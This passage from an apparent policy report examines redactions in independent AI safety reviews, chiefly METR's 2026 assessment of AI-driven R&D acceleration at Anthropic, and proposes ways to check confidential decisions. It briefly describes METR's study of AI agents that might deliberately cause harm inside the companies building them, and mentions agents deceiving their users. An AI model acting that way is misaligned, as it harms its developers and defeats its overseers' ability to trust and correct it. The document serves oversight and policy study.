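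The terms for these reviews and for two others by METR, which the following sections describe, compare as follows:

| Review | What the company could remove | What the reviewer could publish regardless |
|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Its assessments, and whether it thinks each redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | The effect of redactions, and any refusal to confirm a staff account |
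| METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Its broad conclusions on risk, and whether they depended on redacted evidence |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Non-public evidence that the company had not approved for release | Everything else, because the companies had no editorial control |

### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, which METR published on November 5, 2026, is the clearest case so far of a report that gives its conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI speeds up its own development enough, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

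The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was separate from the embedded reviews and had begun well before them. METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal forecasts, staff surveys and records of how much code people and AI agents had written. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

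METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic builds from many test scores. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

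METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On the simplest assumption, that the causes add up, Anthropic would now be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and did not yet replace them.

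METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

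METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed data description. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what they covered. METR said the result did not achieve "transparency on evidence", and that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. A German translation of METR's explanation appears in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

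The redactions affected the findings as well as the evidence for them. METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, because the cause of the speed-up was both the subject of the review and a valuable trade secret. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and an outsider cannot tell how many of the redactions protected the public rather than the company's lead.

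Readers can roughly check the trend against public models. The system card for Haiku 5.5, another Claude model, had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The claims about causes and bottlenecks are much harder to check. For the bottlenecks, readers have a tentative conclusion from people who changed their minds several times, but they cannot see the material that led to those changes.

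METR could still correct a misleading impression without revealing secrets. After reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rivals can't copy anything from that statement, but investors and officials can learn from it which way to adjust their estimates.

### Reports that lost less to redaction

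METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public version. METR published six main findings on what harm agents could do, why they might try and whether they would have the chance.

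Readers of that report appear to have lost much less information to the companies' power over evidence, probably because of the report's subject. METR can describe an agent that deceives its users without explaining how the developer trained it. It could also draw on its own tests of the models, and a finding about four companies does not depend on any one company's secret.

METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 also contained redactions. Lucas Sato, answering readers on METR's behalf, said they covered details of how a checklist of assurances was worded, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them had affected the conclusions.

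If a regulator refuses a release because a model is too good at hacking, it can therefore expect to publish most of its reasons, but not the attacks. A decision about how a company trains its models, or how fast it is progressing, will be much harder to explain in public.

### Checking a decision when the evidence is secret

Supporters of confidential review can argue that redaction does not harm the decision, because the reviewer reads the full report and decides before any pages are blacked out. On this view, redaction affects only outsiders, who never had the power to decide.

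Reviewers do not always see everything. In METR's study, Anthropic withheld some relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Publication can reveal such gaps, because a former employee or a rival's engineer may notice that the reviewer never mentions an obvious source of evidence.

Outside readers also catch errors of judgement. METR said much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have combined it differently. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR had not expected much acceleration, because he thought public information made it obvious. Such a disagreement improves a reviewer's work only if both sides can see the evidence. Reviewers may also take more care when they know hostile experts will read their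 reasoning.

Secrecy can weaken the reviewers' decision slightly and makes it much harder for outsiders to check. The main proposed remedy is to give a second body full access. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic so that legislators can see the full report and whatever else the company knows. Congress has the authority to do this, but few members could judge the evidence without expert help, and Congress cannot guarantee secrecy. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him.

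A small technical panel would probably do the job better. It would read the sealed record, analyse the evidence for itself and publish whether it agreed with the reviewer. If 50 employees and six reviewers already know a training method, three more readers would raise the expected number of leaks by about 5 per cent, assuming everyone is equally likely to leak it.

The panel's effect on decisions would depend on why reviewers make mistakes. Suppose reviewers make 10 wrong decisions in every 100, six because they misjudge the evidence and four because the developer withheld some of it. If the panel catches 70 per cent of the misjudgements but sees only the same record, about six wrong decisions remain, four of them due to missing evidence. The panel therefore needs the power to ask the developer for more evidence. Its members also should not depend on the reviewer for future work.

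Redactions could also expire. Most training methods lose their value within a few years, so a law could require a developer to publish a redacted passage after two years unless it can show a new reason to keep it secret. Passages about dangerous biology would need an exception. Publication would come too late to affect the decision, but a reviewer who expects it has a reason to be careful now.

Reviewers can turn some conclusions into predictions that outsiders can test without seeing secrets. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace, and releases models as readily as before, its public models should advance about as far in the next year as they once did in two. Independent testers could measure whether they do. A reviewer with binding authority who approves a model could likewise publish in advance which kinds of incident would show that the approval was wrong.

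A law would also have to say what a developer can never remove from a published decision. That could include the model's name, the question, the outcome, how confident the reviewer was, what the developer refused to provide, and whether the outcome depended on redacted evidence. None of these would help a rival train a better model. Naming an unreleased model might affect a share price, however, so the reviewer would have to publish to everyone at the same time.
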